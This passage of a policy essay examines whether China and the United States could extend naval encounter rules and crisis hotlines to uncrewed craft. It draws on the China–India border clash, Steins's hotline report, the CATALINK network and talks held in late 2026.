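An agreement can partly survive a serious clash, as happened on the border between China and India. The two countries had agreed to limit their forces and weapons there, but deadly fighting broke out in 2020. CNAS suggests that the agreements may still have saved lives, because the troops fought with fists and clubs instead of firearms. Cooperation kept breaking down afterwards, and some Indians came to regard the agreements as nearly meaningless.

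The limits on the military build-up failed, while the restraint on guns seems to have held, at least during the fighting. This fits Schelling's idea that people coordinate more easily on a difference in kind, such as "no gas", than on a difference in degree. If the same is true at sea, rivals may be more likely to keep to "do not jam the sensors that prevent collisions" in a crisis than to "stay well clear". But the Indian case is only one example, and it involved soldiers who could see each other.

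A right to suspend the rules would let a government stop following them openly instead of cheating. CNAS includes such a right at every stage, presumably because governments would be reluctant to sign without it. In a crisis, though, announcing a suspension would be a coercive signal. A government that only wanted to send its boats closer to the rival's coast might appear to be preparing to attack. Requiring two days' notice would give diplomats some time, but a navy that feared a surprise attack would probably not wait.

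### Will anyone answer the phone?

When a boat's behaviour needs explaining, people on the two sides have to talk to each other. *Securing the Signal* (Steins, 2025), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, examines the failures of crisis hotlines between nuclear-armed states. Its cases involve leaders and commanders, not uncrewed craft, but a dispute about a patrol boat could be handled over the same hotlines.

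A government may refuse to answer. China did not respond to the United States after the Americans shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in 2023. A Chinese working paper that year supported better crisis communication only once wider security conditions had improved. Shugart similarly thinks Beijing has treated hotlines as a reward for less hostile American behaviour. A hotline that works only when relations are good would do little to help a navy explain why its boat had just fired at a Chinese ship.

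Rivals can also use a working communication line to make threats. American and Russian forces in Syria had a line for keeping out of each other's way, and Steins says Russia later used it for ambiguous threats. On one occasion, Russia warned the Americans to leave a position before an attack, and the Americans replied that they were staying. The Russians attacked anyway and suffered dozens of casualties. Both messages had arrived, but in Steins's account the Russians misjudged whether the Americans meant what they said, and a better message format would not have corrected that.

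Callers can also be impostors. Steins cites video calls in which someone impersonated the mayor of Kyiv, and warns that convincing AI-generated voices or faces could provoke a military response. Cyberattacks, or an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics over a wide area, could cut the line.

| Remedy | How it would help | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Shared rules for hotlines | States promise to answer at any hour, avoid threats and confirm who is speaking | Mistrust makes agreement slow, and a state can still ignore the call |
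| Regular use | Daily messages and notices of missile tests keep the line working and familiar | Notices may reveal military activity |
| A hardened network | Messages can take other routes if one link fails | It is expensive, and a rival may see it as preparation for war |
| Biometric checks | A fingerprint or iris scan makes impersonation harder | Governments may object to handing over personal data |

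Steins rates iris scans as more secure than voiceprints and harder to misuse. A scan would confirm an admiral's identity, but not that the admiral was telling the truth about a software fault. For incidents at sea, regular use of the line is probably the most valuable of these remedies. It costs little, and duty officers who exchange routine messages every day will quickly notice if the line stops working. According to Steins, American and Russian nuclear risk centres already have daily exchanges.

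The Institute for Security and Technology has designed a hardened network called CATALINK. The institute's *Strengthening Nuclear Crisis Communications* (2025) describes it as a multilateral system that would add to existing hotlines between pairs of nuclear-armed states. Its central device, the PUCK, is a simple, secure messenger that would travel with a country's leader. The devices would use a global mesh network, which can route messages along many paths, so messages could still arrive if the internet, power supply or undersea cables failed. The institute says the technology is viable and the blueprint exists, but it is still urging governments to adopt the system.

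CATALINK's design is open source, so a suspicious government could inspect it for hidden weaknesses, which would be an advantage in any system that rival navies had to share. But CATALINK is a network for presidents, who are unlikely to answer within the three minutes that a frigate allows before firing at a small boat's engines, and officers might be reluctant to ask them. A similar link between naval operations centres would be more useful in such a dispute.

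### Talks in late 2026

China and the United States discuss military crises more regularly than they did when Shugart published his proposals. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) reports that both sides confirmed the AI channel. It is unclear whether an "AI incident" would include a naval boat that misread a warning.

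Sputnik's *Chinese, US Military to Sign Memorandum on Strengthening Contacts in Crisis* (2026) cites Chinese state television as saying the Chinese and US militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) describes that meeting as a discussion of how to carry out what the presidents had agreed, and does not mention a signing.

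The most relevant talks took place in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, under a 1998 maritime consultation agreement. Chinese and US officers reviewed how their forces had applied the 2014 encounter rules over the past year and discussed ways to improve safety. CNAS would have the two sides negotiate Shugart's small amendments in this kind of forum, but the Chinese statement in China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) does not mention uncrewed craft. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026) reports that the two sides also settled the agenda for their 2027 working group meetings, but it does not list the topics.

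Chinese officials and commentators now speak favorably of crisis communication in general. At a summit with Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for mechanisms to reduce misjudgment and keep friction from escalating. Song Zhongping, a Chinese military commentator, told Global Times that the two militaries should regularly refine their rules because an unintended incident could have wider consequences. These statements don't show whether China would keep answering calls during a confrontation, which American officials have doubted.

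The declaration the three presidents issued in Shenzhen is narrower. In the Chinese text, Xinhua's *中俄美元首和平宣言* (2026), they promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but do not mention encounters at sea or autonomous systems.

At a conference in Geneva that week, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to draw up an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons within two years. They could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this failure to opposition from the United States and Russia.

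The Geneva work is unlikely to cover warning shots or shadowing. In Sputnik's Chinese-language report *各国同意两年内制定监管致命自主武器协议* (2026), the conference's president says the next stage will determine which weapons international humanitarian law should prohibit and which it should only regulate. That law governs armed conflict, but most coercive encounters happen before a conflict begins. A new instrument might limit the weapons an autonomous patrol boat could carry or the targets it could choose. It would probably not cover how the boat should respond to a hail, and it might not apply to an unarmed boat that followed a warship for a month.

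Any decision in Geneva also requires consensus, so one country can block it. China and the United States could add uncrewed craft to their own encounter rules without asking anyone else, and their officers already meet every year to review those rules.
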